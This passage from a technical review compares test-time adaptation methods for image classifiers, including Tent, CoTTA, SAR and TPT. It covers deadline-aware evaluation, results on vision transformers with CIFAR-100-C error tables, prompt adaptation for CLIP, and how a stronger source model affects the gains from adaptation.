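With hard deadlines, Tent returns predictions for 41.2% of the batches and classifies 40.3% of those images correctly, so its overall accuracy is 16.6%. When a user is waiting, Tent's extra delay is about 57 milliseconds and *T* − λ is about 10, so each prediction keeps 15% of its value.

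The two protocols rank Tent and re-estimation in opposite orders at full speed. Tent beats re-estimation by 7 points in the experiments by Alfarra and colleagues, but scores 14 points below it under Tempora's hard deadlines. Most of the difference comes from how each protocol treats missed batches. Alfarra and colleagues' test is closer to the conditions in a car with enough hardware to predict on every frame while a second copy of the model trains, and Tempora's is closer to those in a cheap camera with one small processor.

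Computing time affects the ranking much less when the stream is slow. The average rank correlation between the hard-deadline scores and ordinary accuracy was −0.19 when batches arrived every 39.9 milliseconds and 0.97 when they arrived every 159.6 milliseconds. An application with that much time between batches can largely rely on rankings that ignore computing time, at least for the nine methods tested, which did not include CoTTA.

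When total computing time was limited to one extra second, Tent and ETA adapted on about 18 batches per corruption. Their accuracy after freezing was 0.1%, because the running averages of their batch statistics had not yet settled. SHOT-IM, which started from the source model's statistics, kept an accuracy of 32.2%. Adapting briefly after a sudden change and then freezing the model may therefore be much worse than not adapting, unless the frozen statistics are reliable.

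### Tent and CoTTA on vision transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance across the features of a single image, so a batch with only one class can't distort these values. But layer normalisation also stores no statistics to re-estimate, so Tent and CoTTA lose the immediate correction that batch normalisation gives them.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation*, tested both methods on a ViT-B/16. They tried CoTTA with all weights trained and with only the normalisation scales and shifts trained. These are average error rates on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, with a reset before each corruption:

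| Method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| Tent | 44.2% | 62.7% |
| CoTTA, normalisation weights | 46.6% | 45.5% |
| CoTTA, normalisation weights, no restoration | 46.8% | 49.8% |
| CoTTA, all weights | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoTTA, all weights, no restoration | 89.6% | 98.5% |
| SAR | 42.0% | 42.1% |
| RoTTA | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| ROID | 31.8% | 99.0% |

No version of Tent or CoTTA beats the source model on average. Training only the normalisation weights makes CoTTA much safer, and random restoration matters greatly when CoTTA trains all its weights. The best method also depends on batch size. ROID is by far the best with batches of 16 but gets almost every image wrong with batches of 1.

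Tent's average combines large gains with large losses. With batches of 16, Tent lowers the error on defocus blur from 32.0% to 16.3% but raises the error on contrast from 60.3% to 85.9%. It raises the error on all five corruptions where the source model's error is above 60%, and lowers it on nine of the ten where the source model's error is below 40%. We would expect this pattern if adaptation works only when most pseudo-labels are right from the start.

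Tent can improve on the source model even when the architecture is a transformer. On ImageNet-C with a ViT and batches of 64, Alfarra and colleagues found that Tent lowered the average error from 70.1% to 55.0%. It even helped on Gaussian noise, where the source model's error was 90.5%. Wang, Luo and colleagues, using batches of 16, found that Tent did worse than the source model on ImageNet-C. Their common setting was the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, which is Tent's usual choice for small convolutional networks on CIFAR but may be too high for a transformer. Tuning may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of architecture.

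The same doubt applies to CoTTA with all weights trained. With batches of 16, it makes 625 updates on 10,000 images before each reset, fewer than the 750 in the original CIFAR stream, so the number of updates can't explain its failure. The smaller batches and the learning rate are more plausible causes.

Architecture also changes the effect of a time limit. With a ResNet-50, Tent overtakes SAR on the constant-speed stream. With the ViT, SAR's lead without a time limit is so large that it still has the lower error on this stream, at 54.5% compared with 61.1% for Tent.

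### Vision-language models

CLIP, a vision-language model, classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lorry", and picking the closest match. A method can therefore adapt the text prompt and leave the network unchanged. Wang, Luo and colleagues describe one such method, TPT (2022), which makes several altered views of each test image, discards those with uncertain predictions, and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of the average prediction.

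Because TPT averages the predictions before computing entropy, its loss depends on whether the views agree. Suppose one view gives "lorry" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, but their average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69. Tent's loss can be low even when two confident predictions contradict each other, while minimising TPT's loss pushes the views towards the same answer. If the prompt is reset for each image, TPT is episodic, so the speed of the shift doesn't affect it.

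*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), a controlled comparison, attributes stable gains mainly to the evidence a method draws from the test data and the reliability of its substitute for labels. It also warns that the model's features may collapse when the mix of classes shifts severely. It identifies two open problems, choosing the best approach during deployment and adjusting it automatically as the distribution keeps changing.

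### Do stronger source models leave less to gain?

Architectures with lower unadapted error leave less error to remove, but adaptation doesn't always improve them less. In the tests by Alfarra and colleagues where the stream waits for each method to finish adapting, the ViT's unadapted error on ImageNet-C was 12 points lower than the ResNet-50's. Tent's improvement shrank from 24.7 points on the ResNet-50 to 15.1 on the ViT, while SAR's was about the same on both (25.8 and 26.3 points).

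Adaptation can reduce error only slightly when the source model already makes very few mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues measured an error of 2.8% for an unadapted ViT trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images generated by a diffusion model. Tent lowered the error to 2.5%, while CoTTA, when it updated only the normalisation weights, left it unchanged.

Better training can also reduce the gain from adaptation. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with AugMix and PixMix, which mix altered images into the training data to make a model more robust. Adaptation raised the accuracy of these networks much less than that of networks with ordinary training. When fully trained, however, they still had the highest accuracy after adaptation, so a small gain from adaptation is no reason to prefer a weaker source model.
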